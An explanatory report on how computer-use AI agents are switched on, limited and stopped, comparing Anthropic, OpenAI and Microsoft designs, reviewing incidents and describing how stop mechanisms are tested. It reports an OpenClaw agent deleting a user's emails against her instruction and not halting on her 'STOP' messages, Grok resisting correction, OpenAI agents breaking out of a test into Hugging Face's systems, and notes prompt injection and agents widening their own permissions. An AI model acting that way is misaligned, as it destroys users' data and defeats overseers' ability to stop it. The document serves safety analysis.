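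Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* describes Claude Code run from a terminal around June 2026. Computer use was off by default. Users had to enable it once for each project, grant two macOS permissions, and approve each app the first time Claude needed it in a session. It also required an interactive session, so a script couldn't start it with nobody there to answer prompts.

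When Claude took control, the user saw a notification that pressing Esc would stop it. Pressing Esc in any window made Claude Code abort the current action, bring back the apps it had hidden and return control to the user. Claude Code also kept the key press from reaching the app underneath. Esc normally closes dialog boxes, and Anthropic wanted to prevent a prompt injection from using the key to dismiss one. As a result, the key press couldn't cancel a drag in the file manager, so Claude Code had to release any held mouse button itself.

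Pressing Esc stops Claude with a single human action, as ISO 13850 requires, but it doesn't withdraw any permissions. Approvals last for the whole session, so Claude can return to the same apps without asking when the user gives it another instruction. The stop also seems to depend on Claude Code being able to respond. A lock let only one session control the computer at a time, and if that session crashed, Claude Code released the lock once it detected that the process had ended. A frozen process hasn't ended, so the user would probably have to close the terminal.

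The lock prevents two Claude Code sessions from controlling the pointer at the same time, so the user knows which one Esc will stop. It does not cover agents from other companies, which could keep clicking after the user presses Esc.

Claude Code's limits depended on the kind of app. Claude could only look at browsers and trading platforms, could click but not type in terminals and code editors, and had full control of everything else. Blocking typing keeps the agent from entering commands in a terminal, but clicking "Run" in a code editor can still start a program. The user saw an extra warning before approving an app with broad powers, such as the Mac's System Settings.

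By November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, the desktop app blocked some sensitive apps by default, including trading and cryptocurrency platforms, and users could add others to a blocklist. Claude can still open an unapproved app through an approved one. If it clicks a link in an approved email program, the link may open in Chrome even if the user hasn't approved Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the link from opening, and opening a link can be enough to confirm a subscription.

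Anthropic also trains Claude to avoid risky operations, such as transferring money or deleting files, but warns that Claude may occasionally do them anyway. This training makes errors less likely, but unlike a clamp or a blocked app, it doesn't impose a limit that holds whatever the model outputs.

The largest change came in September 2026, when Claude began working in background windows on the Mac. Android Authority's *Here's how both Claude and you can use the same computer simultaneously* (2026) reported that the user could keep working while Claude did its task. As of November, this was the default on macOS 15 and later. Claude left the user's pointer and keyboard alone, generally waited if the user was typing, and asked once per session before taking over the full screen. Users could choose the older arrangement with a setting called "Full control".

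A stop key that works everywhere, such as Esc, is awkward in this arrangement because people also press it in their own work. They would either stop the agent by accident or find that Esc no longer closed their dialog boxes. In its November help page, Anthropic says that the user can stop Claude at any point but doesn't name a key. The same page says that Claude keeps working while the user steps away. It also advises users to monitor Claude, especially early on, which they can't do while they are away.

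### What Codex asks and what it refuses to touch

OpenAI brought computer use to Codex, its coding agent, on the Mac in April 2026 and on Windows at the end of May, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Computer Use to Codex App on Windows*. The Codex app later became the new ChatGPT desktop app, according to OpenAI's *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app*. By late August, OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* described computer use as a plugin that the user has to install, so it is opt-in.

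OpenAI's *Computer Use*, the documentation for the Mac version of Codex, describes approval by app, as in Claude Code, but the user can also choose "Always allow". Someone who uses three apps in each of four daily sessions would answer 12 prompts a day under Claude Code's per-session rule, and three in total under "Always allow". With fewer prompts, the person may read each one more carefully, but a permanent approval also covers tasks they hadn't thought of when they gave it.

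*Codex Computer Use on Windows* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on a developer's blog, claims that every computer-use action requires explicit approval. In OpenAI's Mac documentation, by contrast, Codex asks for approval for each app and may ask again before a sensitive or disruptive action. The Windows and Mac versions may differ, but an agent that acts every three seconds would have to ask for approval 20 times a minute, and few people would keep reading the prompts for long.

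Codex can't operate terminal apps or itself, because doing so could let it bypass OpenAI's security policies. It also can't log in as an administrator or approve the computer's security and privacy prompts. These bans are stricter than Claude Code's warnings, and they address the problem of an off switch that an agent can click. OpenAI was right to ban Codex from approving these prompts altogether, because an agent that can approve them can widen its own control.

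OpenAI sets a much narrower limit in a code sample for developers. The agent works in a guest machine, a simulated computer inside the real one, and the sample program refuses every input except typing one fixed note, selecting all the text and saving it. A run makes at most six requests to the model. Such a short list of permitted inputs would be useless for general office work but would suit a task that a company repeats every day.

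### Codex on a locked Mac

Codex used to stop controlling a Mac when the screen locked. OpenAI's *Use your computer with Codex* warns of this as an inconvenience, but it also gave users an escape hatch, because they could lock the Mac without any help from the agent's program.

In May 2026 OpenAI added *locked use*, which lets Codex work on a locked Mac. heise online's *OpenAI Codex controls Mac even in locked state* reports that the ordinary macOS permissions aren't enough for this, so OpenAI had to install an authorization plug-in, which takes part in unlocking the computer. Locked use is off until the user enables it. When a task needs an app, Codex briefly unlocks the Mac, covers every display and blocks local use.

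If anyone touches the keyboard, mouse or trackpad, Codex locks the Mac again and can't unlock it until a person has unlocked it manually. MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* describes a picture from OpenAI in which the covered screen shows a message inviting the person to press any key or click. Of the stops compared here, this is the closest to a kill switch in the machine builder's sense, because the person doesn't have to remember a particular key and the stop lasts until they deliberately unlock the computer.

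This stop requires someone to be at the Mac, but the feature is meant for people who are elsewhere and send tasks from a phone. Codex also covers the displays, so a colleague in the room can't see whether anything is going wrong. The stop works only if Codex detects the key press. Enabling locked use therefore replaces a stop that macOS carried out with one that Codex carries out, so the user should also know how to cut the computer's power or network connection.

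At launch OpenAI offered neither computer use nor locked use in the European Economic Area, the UK or Switzerland.

### Permissions that the operating system controls

macOS requires two permissions before a program can operate other apps. Accessibility lets it click and type, and Screen Recording lets it see the screen. These permissions are broad. In the words of heise online, a program that has both "can fundamentally do anything on the computer". The finer choice of which apps an agent may use comes from the agent's own software, so it is only as reliable as that software.

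Withdrawing the Accessibility permission in System Settings is an escape hatch because a person can do it without the agent's cooperation. It is slow, though, since it takes several clicks with a pointer that the agent may also be moving. The permission may also cover more programs than the person expects. For Claude Code, Anthropic tells users to check that their terminal app is on the Screen Recording list. If the terminal holds the permission, other programs started from it may be able to use it too.

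Windows lets an ordinary program move the mouse without asking the user, but its integrity levels keep a program from injecting input into a higher-ranked one. Most programs run at medium integrity, and those that a person starts as administrator run at high integrity. A gesture mouse running at medium integrity can therefore click in a browser but not in an administrator's window. This protects administrator programs from an uncontrolled pointer, but someone with no other mouse can get stuck when an installer opens. For this reason, Microsoft lets signed accessibility tools send input to higher-integrity programs. Running a stop program as administrator would also keep an agent at medium integrity from clicking it away.

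Many Linux desktops use Wayland, a display system in which programs normally can't send input to one another. A program can request control of the pointer through a *portal*, a service that passes the request to the desktop. The desktop then asks the user whether to share the pointer, the keyboard or both. If the desktop also uses libei, it can later pause the program's emulated mouse, so both the opt-in and the escape hatch can be outside the program. Not all desktops support this, and a program with administrator rights can bypass the portal by creating a virtual mouse in the system's kernel.

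None of these gates checks what a click will do. Once a program has permission, macOS and Wayland treat a click on "Delete all" like any other, and Windows does the same in every window the program can reach.

### A separate account and session

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) announced a contained workspace for Copilot Actions, an agent that operates apps and files. Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025) reported that a test with volunteers began that November. The agent has its own Windows account and works in its own session with its own desktop, so it never moves the person's pointer.

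According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), the preview feature was off by default as of 5 December 2025, and only an administrator could turn it on. Doing so enabled it for every user of the computer, so a parent or an IT department could turn it on for people who had never agreed to it. Those users would still have to give the agent a task before it did anything.

An agent working in a separate session can still misfile the user's real documents, because it can have access to the user's own folders. In the first version, turning the feature on gave agents read and write access to six of these folders, including Documents, Downloads and Pictures. Later preview builds asked for consent when an agent requested access, and let users choose for each agent whether to always allow access, ask every time or never allow it.

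Microsoft describes no stop key for the workspace. A user can close the conversation or quit Copilot, and an administrator can turn off the whole feature. Shutting down the computer also stops the agent, but a known problem could make Windows warn that someone else was still using the computer and might lose unsaved work. A user in a hurry could well cancel the shutdown after reading that, and ISO 13850 is meant to prevent this kind of hesitation.

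Microsoft added stronger forms of separation in 2026. *Microsoft Execution Containers*, a Microsoft blog post reproduced on a Windows forum in October, announced the general release of software that restricts which files and network addresses an agent can reach. A coding agent might be allowed to read a server's settings but not change them. The restriction holds whatever the model decides because the agent can't edit the rules. T3's *Windows is getting its most significant upgrade in half a decade* lists OpenAI and the agent OpenClaw as supporters and reports that Anthropic was working on it. The restriction covers only files and networks, so it wouldn't prevent a wrong click in an app the agent is allowed to use.

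Microsoft's *Windows 365 at Ignite 2026* (17 November 2026) presents new features for Cloud PCs, which are Windows computers that run in a data centre, and for the agents that use them. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft is giving agents their own Cloud PC capabilities*, a company can give an agent its own Cloud PC, with its own identity and tighter permissions than a human employee has. An agent that goes out of control there can't reach the files on employees' own computers unless the company has connected them, and an administrator should be able to shut down the whole Cloud PC without interrupting a person's work.

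### Sharing the pointer or keeping it

A gesture mouse has to control the person's own pointer, since that is its purpose. The designer of an agent can either let the agent share that pointer and provide a stop key, or give the agent its own session.

When a person and an agent share a screen and mouse, the person can see the pointer go to the wrong window and press Esc. They can't do much else with the computer in the meantime, so they have some reason to keep watching. But if both move the mouse at once, a click can land where neither intended, and typing can end up in the wrong field. 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude’s computer use to run in the background on Mac* calls computer use "a lot less helpful" when the agent takes over the cursor. Anthropic and OpenAI are both moving towards having agents work in the background, which suggests that many users feel the same.

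An agent that runs in a separate session does not compete with the user for the pointer. This is a considerable advantage for someone who controls a computer by gaze and has only one pointer. The operating system can also close the session without the agent's help and set limits on the agent's account.

A person who checks on an agent only occasionally takes longer to notice its mistakes. If the agent acts every three seconds and the person checks every ten minutes, the agent will take an average of 100 further actions after a mistake before the person can notice it.

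However, people in the experiments with supervised agents accepted wrong results even while watching, so visibility protects less than it may seem to. A person watching a shared pointer will probably catch a wild movement or a wrong window, but not a plausible wrong number in a form. A separate session with strict limits gives some protection against both kinds of error because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing them.

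Background work on the person's own desktop falls between these designs. Nous Research's *Computer Use* describes an agent, Hermes, that works on macOS, Windows and Linux without moving the person's cursor or changing which window receives their typing. Claude and Codex do something similar on the Mac. The person can keep using the mouse, but the agent still uses their account, apps and files. Anthropic states that no sandbox or similar barrier separates Claude from the person's applications. Errors are therefore as easy to miss as in a separate session, but there is no containment to limit the damage.

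A person and an agent can still interfere with each other when they share an app or a clipboard. Codex takes control of the app it operates, so OpenAI advises people to let it use a different browser from their own. OpenAI also advises against running two tasks in the same app. If the clipboard is shared, the agent could copy something between the person's copy and paste, and the person would then paste the agent's text.

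A sensible division would be to have the agent do long, reversible tasks in a separate session, with access only to the folders it needs, and to bring risky steps back to the person's own screen. For example, an agent could compare flights in its own session, then show the booking page to the person, who would click "Pay". The agent's software would have to recognise the risky steps, and an approved list of actions, like the one in OpenAI's sample, does that more reliably than the model's own judgement.

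The table compares the products using their makers' descriptions. PyAutoGUI's fail-safe is the only stop listed for which users' error messages also confirm when it triggers.

| Product and date of description | How it is switched on | Main limits | How a person stops it | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyAutoGUI (undated) | Someone runs a script | Pause of 0.1 seconds after each call | Push the pointer into a corner | The script ends unless it catches the error |
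| XREAL glasses (undated) | Setting, off by default | Five sensitivity levels | Remove the hand, make a fist or press an assigned shortcut key | The cursor can resume when the hand returns or opens |
| Mantis (undated) | Shortcut or icon, once per session | Controls only its own map | Same shortcut or icon; also pauses in a hidden tab | The camera is off until the user turns gestures on again |
| Claude Code in a terminal, from Anthropic (June 2026) | Enabled once per project | Approval per app and session; view-only or click-only for some apps | Esc anywhere, or Ctrl+C in the terminal | App approvals last until the session ends |
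| Claude desktop app on a Mac, from Anthropic (November 2026) | Setting | Approval per app; blocklist | "At any point"; no key named | Not described |
| Codex on a Mac, from OpenAI (2026) | Plugin that the user installs | Approval per app; no terminals or permission prompts | Stop the task or take over; in locked use, any local input | In locked use, Codex can't unlock the Mac until the person does |
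| Windows agent workspace, from Microsoft (December 2025) | Administrator's setting, for all users | Separate account and session; folder permissions | Close the conversation or quit Copilot | Feature stays on until an administrator turns it off |

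## Incidents in which a stop failed, was missing or went unused

The cases below are some of the occasions when people needed a stop, and the evidence for them varies in strength. One rests on a user's account and on published code, one on a lawsuit whose claims the defendant denies, and one on surveillance video.

### An agent that ignored messages telling it to stop

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta Superintelligence, gave the open-source AI agent OpenClaw access to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, she wrote that the agent began deleting her inbox anyway, and that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini it was running on. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports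 that the agent trashed and archived hundreds of emails, and that Yue stopped it by killing all its processes on that computer.

The agent searched the mailbox and moved messages through typed commands, without using Yue's mouse pointer. The case is still relevant to agents that do use a pointer, because Yue tried to stop this one by writing to it, and users of any agent that takes orders by chat are likely to do the same.

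A screenshot that Willison describes shows her messages. At 6:00 pm she asked what was going on. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, one of them with a comment about looping until everything old was gone. The times are only to the minute, so between one and three minutes passed from her first order to her last, and running to the computer took more time. An agent that acts every three seconds would perform 20 to 60 actions in those one to three minutes, and here a single action could trash a batch of messages.

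Yue's messages probably failed because OpenClaw did not recognise them as stop commands. The program compares each incoming message with a list of stop phrases, and a match aborts the run whatever the model is doing. According to OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a record of a change to the code, the earlier version recognised only the command /stop and six single words (stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt), and only when the message contained nothing else. None of Yue's messages matched, so OpenClaw presumably treated them as ordinary conversation. This is an inference from the code, but PC Gamer (2026) quotes a reply telling her that "stop" alone would have worked.

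Strict matching prevents false activations. If every message containing "stop" counted, "stop sending me this newsletter" would abort the agent's work. But strict matching also misses genuine stop requests that are worded differently, as those from frightened people probably will be. A dedicated button avoids this trade-off because pressing it can only mean stop.

The code change expanded the list of stop phrases to 20 and made OpenClaw ignore trailing punctuation. It still included a test to confirm that "do not do that" would not stop the agent, but the release notes that followed, OpenClaw (2026), list that phrase as a stop. The Openclaw Newsletter (2026) announced the release on 25 February, two days after Yue's post. The notes don't mention her, but three of her four messages are now on the list word for word.

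Other wordings can still fail. OpenClaw's current help page, *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, now lists "halt" but no longer lists "wait". "Stop deleting my emails" isn't on the list, so the model would receive it as an ordinary message. As of autumn 2026, according to OpenClaw's *Command queue*, such a message reaches a busy agent before its next decision, but commands that are already running finish first. A single command that loops through the whole inbox could delete everything before the model receives the message. An optional setting makes any new message abort the current run, but it isn't the default.

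According to the help page, users should stop the agent's background processes by asking the agent to kill them. That works for a process the agent has simply left running, but it isn't an escape hatch, because it needs the agent's cooperation.

The reason the agent started deleting is less certain. Yue blames *compaction*, in which a program shortens an agent's earlier conversation to make room for new material. She says her real inbox was large enough to trigger it, and that the instruction to wait was lost in the process. This is plausible, but it is her own account. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) relies on a single press report of that account, and PC Gamer raised the possibility that none of it was real.

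When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it answered that it did and had violated it. That seems to contradict the idea that the instruction was lost, but her question repeated the instruction, so the agent could have answered the same way even if it had lost the original.

Whatever the cause, only an instruction in the conversation protected the inbox. If the email connection had let the agent read messages but required approval to move them, forgetting the instruction would have done no harm. Killing the processes was a real escape hatch because the operating system can end them regardless of what the agent does, but Yue had to get to the computer to do it. Anyone who directs an agent from a phone also needs to be able to use the phone to cut off the agent's access, for example by withdrawing its mailbox permission through the email provider.

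### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid robot company Figure AI, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he claims that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives. He also claims it had dismissed several of his proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly.

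Thubron reports more of the allegations in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*. Gruendel says he warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had cut a quarter-inch gash into a steel refrigerator door during a malfunction. He also says Figure "gutted" a safety plan he had presented to prospective investors, and did so in the same month it closed a large funding round. Figure says that it dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations are false.

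Gruendel reportedly also alleges that Figure cancelled a project to certify its robots' emergency stop. Thubron doesn't mention this claim, so it calls for even more caution than the others. Even if it is true, the robots may still have had a working stop, since certification only means that someone has checked the stop against a standard. But humanoids fall when they lose power, so checking what happens after someone presses the button matters more for them than for an arm bolted to the floor.

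The refrigerator door incident raises a different problem, which is that a person may not be able to press a stop button in time. In the robot-arm experiment by Helander and colleagues, practised men needed at least a quarter of a second to stop a machine they were watching. A robot hand moving at 2 metres a second travels half a metre in that time. A stop button might prevent a second blow, but softening the first would require a limit on speed or force. Neither report explains how the malfunction ended.

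Gruendel worked for Figure, lost his job and sued. The parties dispute why he lost it and how dangerous the robots were. Both reports describe the filing of the lawsuit, so they can't show whether it has since gone to trial, been settled or been dismissed.

### A stop button that nobody pressed

Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station in Somerville, near Boston. The steps caught his clothing, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez writes that the station's cameras recorded people going by for over twenty minutes, and that none of them used the marked stop button nearby. A transit employee switched the escalator off at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later. Perez uses the case to show how even the simplest kind of stop can fail.

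Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* counts about 12 people who walked past and puts the first emergency call at roughly 18 minutes, while Perez puts the call at about 20 minutes. He adds that the riders were using a parallel staircase, and that two of them pulled at McCluskey briefly before moving on. Those two were evidently willing to help but didn't press the button either, perhaps because they hadn't noticed it or thought that only staff could use it. The video can't show what they were thinking or whether an earlier stop would have saved him.

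On 31 July a woman's clothing caught in the same escalator. This time a fellow rider pressed the emergency stop, and she escaped with a hand injury, according to Elevator World's *MBTA Escalator's Incident Resulting in Man's Death Sees Second Mishap* (2026). WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the person just ahead of her pressed the stop.

The second case shows that people could find and use the button, but it doesn't explain why they used it only then. The rider in July was right beside the accident, whereas many of those in February came across a man already lying there. The death had also been in the news, and The Nightly's *Escalator accident* reports that the transit authority stressed afterwards that anyone may press the red button. In June the neighbouring City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advised riders to note where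 the buttons are as they approach an escalator. Similar advice is sensible for computer users, because it is hard to look up a stop key when the pointer is already moving by itself.

An escalator's stop button takes one press, needs no permission, and guards against a danger that people can see. But someone caught in the escalator depends on other people to press it. Someone who controls a computer by gaze depends in the same way on a caregiver with a stop switch. A colleague who sees a pointer moving on the screen at an empty desk also has reasons to walk past, since the movement may be intentional and the computer belongs to somebody else.

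Perez cites research in which at least one bystander intervened in nine of ten public conflicts, so such inaction may be rare. But those were conflicts between people, where it is clearer how to help. He also notes that anyone can press an escalator's stop button without good reason, and that the sudden stop can injure riders.

### Two robots that kept moving

A robot may do harm and carry on before anyone thinks of stopping it. In 2016 a security robot patrolling a shopping mall in Silicon Valley collided with a small child, who had a scrape and minor bruising. Perez recounts that the robot resumed its patrol once its path was clear, and that the mall took its robots out of service within days. Nobody interrupted the collision. In Perez's view, the technology to detect such a hazard in time was missing. A stop button would have done little, because the harm was probably over in seconds.

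In 2022 a driverless taxi operated by Cruise pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it in San Francisco. The officer evidently had no way to keep the car there. Perez classifies this as a case in which a technical cutoff inside the system eventually worked.

### What 1,213 incidents add

Both robot cases come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Perez used it to examine how often anything stops a harmful AI system. He took the 1,480 incidents recorded by May 2026, set aside 80 to develop his questions, and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. The models first screened out 187 incidents in which AI was not central to the harm. For the remaining 1,213, they recorded what stopped the system, if anything did, and whether a stop would have been feasible.

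In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or about 80%, there was no stop. The mall robot is in this group because Perez doesn't count a withdrawal after the harm was complete as a stop. In the other 241, the stop usually came from an institution, such as a company withdrawing a product or a court or agency giving an order. Only 32 incidents, less than 3% of the total, ended with a technical cutoff inside the system.

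Among the 972 incidents without a stop, Perez distinguishes those where somebody could have used one from those where one was possible but absent. In the second group, the missing element was either technical, such as a sensor or switch that nobody had built, or legal, meaning that nobody had the authority to use or require an existing means. The table groups the incidents by how independently the system acted. Its second and third columns of numbers are calculated from the totals and percentages he reports.

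| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Technical means missing | Legal authority missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-agentic | 883 | 155 | 190 | 71 | 467 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 48 | 103 | 25 | 34 |
| Agentic | 120 | 38 | 47 | 30 | 5 |

Overall, the missing element was legal authority in 506 cases and technology in 126. But it was technology in 30 of the 35 cases involving agentic systems, a group that includes self-driving cars and patrolling robots, and in 51 of the 64 cases of physical harm in which a stop was absent. This supports the engineer's view that building a stop has to come before debating who may use it.

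But the table also shows that an available stop went unused in 47 agentic incidents, compared with 35 in which a stop was missing. The escalator incident is therefore at least as relevant to AI agents as a missing switch is. "Available" covers legal powers as well as switches, so not all 47 incidents involved someone with a button within reach.

These numbers are less firm than they look. The two models agreed on what stopped a system in about 80% of incidents, and on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. Some of that agreement would arise by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

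κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Perez reports 0.46 for what stopped the system and 0.32 for feasibility. The first value implies that the models would have agreed about 63% of the time by chance, largely because "no stop" was the right answer so often. He notes that kappa tends to understate agreement in such cases.

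Perez resolved the two models' disagreements with a set of rules, but decided the cases involving agentic systems or physical harm himself. He fixed the coding questions before any coding began, but registered the rules for resolving disagreements only after both models had finished and he had looked at their disagreements on 200 incidents. He also checked 24 incidents on which the models agreed, mostly difficult ones, and changed the coding of five.

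The breakdown by type of system and harm needs the most caution. Perez didn't register it as a hypothesis, and it relies on the models' labels for autonomy and harm, which matched less often than their labels for what stopped the system. If seven of the 82 agentic incidents without a stop were relabelled from "unused" to "missing", missing stops would outnumber unused ones. Of the 51 physical harms with a technical gap, 15 involved vehicles, nine involved robots, and 18 involved chatbots and similar systems. Those 18 were mostly cases of self-harm or bad medical advice, so they are of very little use to someone building a robot.

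The finding about legal authority also depends partly on a coding rule. Perez counted harms from deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as legal gaps, though he acknowledges that platforms can't reliably screen such content in advance. Someone who gave that limitation more weight would classify many of those gaps as technical.

Perez's categories also fit personal computers poorly. Apart from the technical cutoff, they cover decisions by companies, platforms, courts and agencies. A user killing a program by hand, as Yue did, doesn't clearly fit any category. Her case isn't in his data because it entered the database in June, after his snapshot.

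Among the 1,213 incidents, only the Cruise taxi and the chatbot Grok resisted being stopped. Grok resisted its operators' first attempts to correct it in 2025. The May snapshot predates July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face stopped them without knowing whose they were, and OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later. The two earlier cases are therefore weak evidence about how often newer agents will resist.

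### The stops that nobody reports

An incident database can't show how often stops fail, because it leaves out most of the occasions on which they work. Perez makes the same point about his own data. The incident database accepts near harms, so a timely stop could appear in it, but the press is less likely to report a stop that prevents harm, such as a user pressing the stop key when a gesture mouse drifts.

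The effect on the figures can be large. If f is the true share of emergencies in which the stop fails, and people report failures and successes at different rates, then

share of failures among reports = f × r₁ / (f × r₁ + (1 − f) × r₂),

where r₁ is the chance that someone reports a failure and r₂ the chance that someone reports a success. Suppose stops fail in 5% of emergencies, and people report half of the failures but only 1% of the successes. Failures then make up about 72% of the reports. These rates are invented, but they show that a record full of failed stops is compatible with stops that nearly always work.

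Reporting can depend on events unrelated to the stop. In the second escalator accident, someone promptly switched off the escalator after a hand injury. The accident would probably have attracted little attention if a man hadn't died after an accident on the same escalator five months earlier.

Incident records can also undercount failures, because some are harder to notice than a drowning or a deletion. If an agent misfiles documents overnight or enters a wrong number in a spreadsheet, there may be no visible sign of failure, and its owner may never learn that a stop was needed.

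Yue's messages and the old list of six words document only one case, but they show that a system can fail to recognize a clearly worded order to stop. They don't show how many other users typed "stop" and successfully halted the agent. OpenClaw could count those users, since its reply to a stop command already includes the number of subordinate agents it halted. If makers published how often users triggered a stop, how long it took to work and how often they had to try again, designers would have a failure rate to work with.

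## How stops, limits and defaults are tested

Suppose a programmer has built the gesture mouse with the four states described earlier: off, armed, active and stopped. Its mouse events pass through a small separate program, the gate, which also monitors the stop key and runs the watchdog. Some tests take milliseconds and can run after every code change. Others need a real keyboard, a real desktop or volunteers, so the programmer will probably run them only before a release.

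### Testing one rule at a time

A unit test runs one piece of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For these tests, the programmer replaces the real mouse with a recorder that only lists the events the program tries to send.

To test the default setting, the programmer deletes all saved settings, starts the program and plays it a video of a hand with a raised index finger. The recorder should capture no events. The video needs to show a hand because a video of an empty room would produce no events even if the program were on.

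Limits are most likely to fail at the edges of the screen. One edge test, apparently from PyAutoGUI and hosted by the security company Snyk, tries six points on the screen and six just outside it. One of the outside points has an x equal to the screen's width, the value that Wang and Xie's clamp wrongly lets through. But the test covers only the function that checks whether a point is on the screen. The programmer also has to test that the gesture mouse uses such a function before every move.

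To test how the program handles invalid numbers, the programmer feeds in a frame containing NaN and checks that the recorder lists nothing for it. Checking only that the output lies on a screen can miss a failure, because some clamps turn NaN into an ordinary coordinate at the screen's edge.

To test the stop, the programmer triggers it in the middle of a drag and then plays another 1,000 frames of a raised finger. The recorder should list the release of the mouse button and nothing after it. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions for the programs that run AI agents, recommends ordering such events by sequence number. A test that uses time stamps can mistake an event from the same millisecond as the stop for a later one.

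If all these tests pass, the program's logic is right for the examples the programmer thought of, but the operating system may still not do what the program tells it. Some input libraries test this too. The tests for enigo move the real pointer around a 100-pixel square and read its position back from the system. The tests in Debian's *File: mouse_controller_tests.py* press and release mouse buttons and wait for the system to report each event.

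### Thousands of random inputs

In property-based testing, the programmer writes a rule that must always hold, and a tool generates thousands of inputs to try to break it. For the gesture mouse, one rule is that every click lands on a monitor, however the monitors are arranged. Another is that no button stays down once the program has left the active state. When an input breaks a rule, the tool usually shortens it to the simplest version that still breaks the rule. A failing run of 40 events might shrink to three: thumb out, hand lost, stop.

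Purely random coordinates often miss errors at the edges. Suppose a program fails only when x is exactly 1,920, and the tool picks whole numbers between −10,000 and 10,000. A thousand attempts have about a 5% chance of hitting the error, and ten thousand have about 39%. The tool should favour the edges of each monitor, very large numbers, NaN and infinity.

The order of events matters as much as the coordinates. The gesture mouse has roughly eight kinds of event: switch on, finger up, finger down, thumb out, thumb in, hand lost, stop and reset. These can form 262,144 sequences of six events, and at a millisecond each, a computer can test them all in under five minutes. There are more than a billion sequences of ten events, so the tool can only test a random sample of those.

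These tests find combinations that nobody anticipated, but they detect only violations of written rules. A program that never moves the pointer satisfies every rule about unwanted movement, so the programmer also needs a test that an ordinary gesture works.

### Removing a safeguard to test the tests

A test may pass without checking anything. To find out, the programmer removes a safeguard and reruns the tests to see whether any fail. This is a form of mutation testing, in which people or tools put small errors in a program to see whether its tests catch them.

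If the programmer deletes the check for NaN, the on-screen test may still pass, and only the test that expects no event will fail. A test on a real Windows desktop can also miss a deleted clamp, because Windows moves stray coordinates back onto a screen. The programmer therefore has to check what the program sends as well as where the pointer ends up.

The same check works for numerical limits. If a test requires the pointer to stop within 100 milliseconds, it should fail when the programmer adds a 100-millisecond delay to the gate.

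Some tests switch a robot between enabled and disabled without checking what it does in either state. pyfrc, a library for testing robot code in simulation, includes a test that runs the robot disabled for half a second, enabled for 15 seconds and then disabled again. According to its documentation, such tests mainly make sure that the code doesn't crash. Code that kept commanding the motors while the robot was disabled could presumably pass.

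Somebody also has to notice when a test fails. Joshi's program can run in more than one way, and its default tests passed. Joshi ran every scenario in two of these ways and found that 32 stored results and six test files for one of them had been failing unnoticed.

### PyAutoGUI's own tests

The *Testing* page of PyAutoGUI's manual describes the library's unit tests as "currently not comprehensive". It lists tests of the screen size, the pointer's position, whether a point is on the screen, two kinds of movement, typing and the pause after each call, but not of the corner fail-safe. The newest version of Python the page mentions is 3.4, from 2014, so the library may have gained a fail-safe test since then.

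A test of the pause, apparently from the same suite and also on Snyk, sets the pause to 0.35 seconds, makes three calls and checks that they take between 1.0 and 1.1 seconds in total. The test moves the pointer to (1, 1), one pixel from the corner in each direction, so it doesn't trigger the fail-safe.

A direct test would put the pointer in each of the four corners, call a function and check that it raises the error, then repeat the call from the middle of the screen and check that it doesn't. A harder test would move the pointer into a corner during a two-second drag, when the older code might not check its position. Neither test would show whether a person can get the pointer to a corner within a tenth of a second.

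Existing tests don't always run. A copy of the nixpkgs build recipe for PyAutoGUI, on the code-hosting site Tangled, only loads the library on a virtual display, a screen that exists in a server's memory. The packagers at nixpkgs, a large collection of software packages, disabled the tests, explaining in a comment that such a display can't provide things like a keyboard and mouse. Debian's *control* file for the same library lists a plugin for running tests on a virtual display, so the two groups of packagers seem to disagree about how much a virtual display can do.

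According to Debian's *stable changelog* (2024), its packagers extended the time limit of one PyAutoGUI test in October 2024 to allow for slow computers, then disabled some flaky tests (tests that pass on some runs and fail on others) in November. The changelog doesn't list which tests were disabled. Disabling a flaky test is reasonable when it checks how fast text appears, but a flaky test of a stop may mean the stop itself is unreliable.

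Every test on a virtual display could pass without anyone pressing a physical key, so the tests could miss a disconnected keyboard or another program that has claimed the stop shortcut.

### Causing faults on purpose

In fault injection, the programmer causes a fault while the program is running. For the gesture mouse, the most revealing moment is in the middle of a drag, when the button is down. Faults that look alike to the user can reach the gate in quite different forms:

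| Fault during a drag | What the gate receives | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Someone covers the camera, or the hand leaves its view | Fresh frames without a hand | The gate releases the button and the program returns to armed |
| Someone unplugs the camera | No frames | The same, after the watchdog's time limit |
| The camera keeps sending its last picture | Fresh frames with the same raised finger | The gate treats identical pictures as a lost signal |
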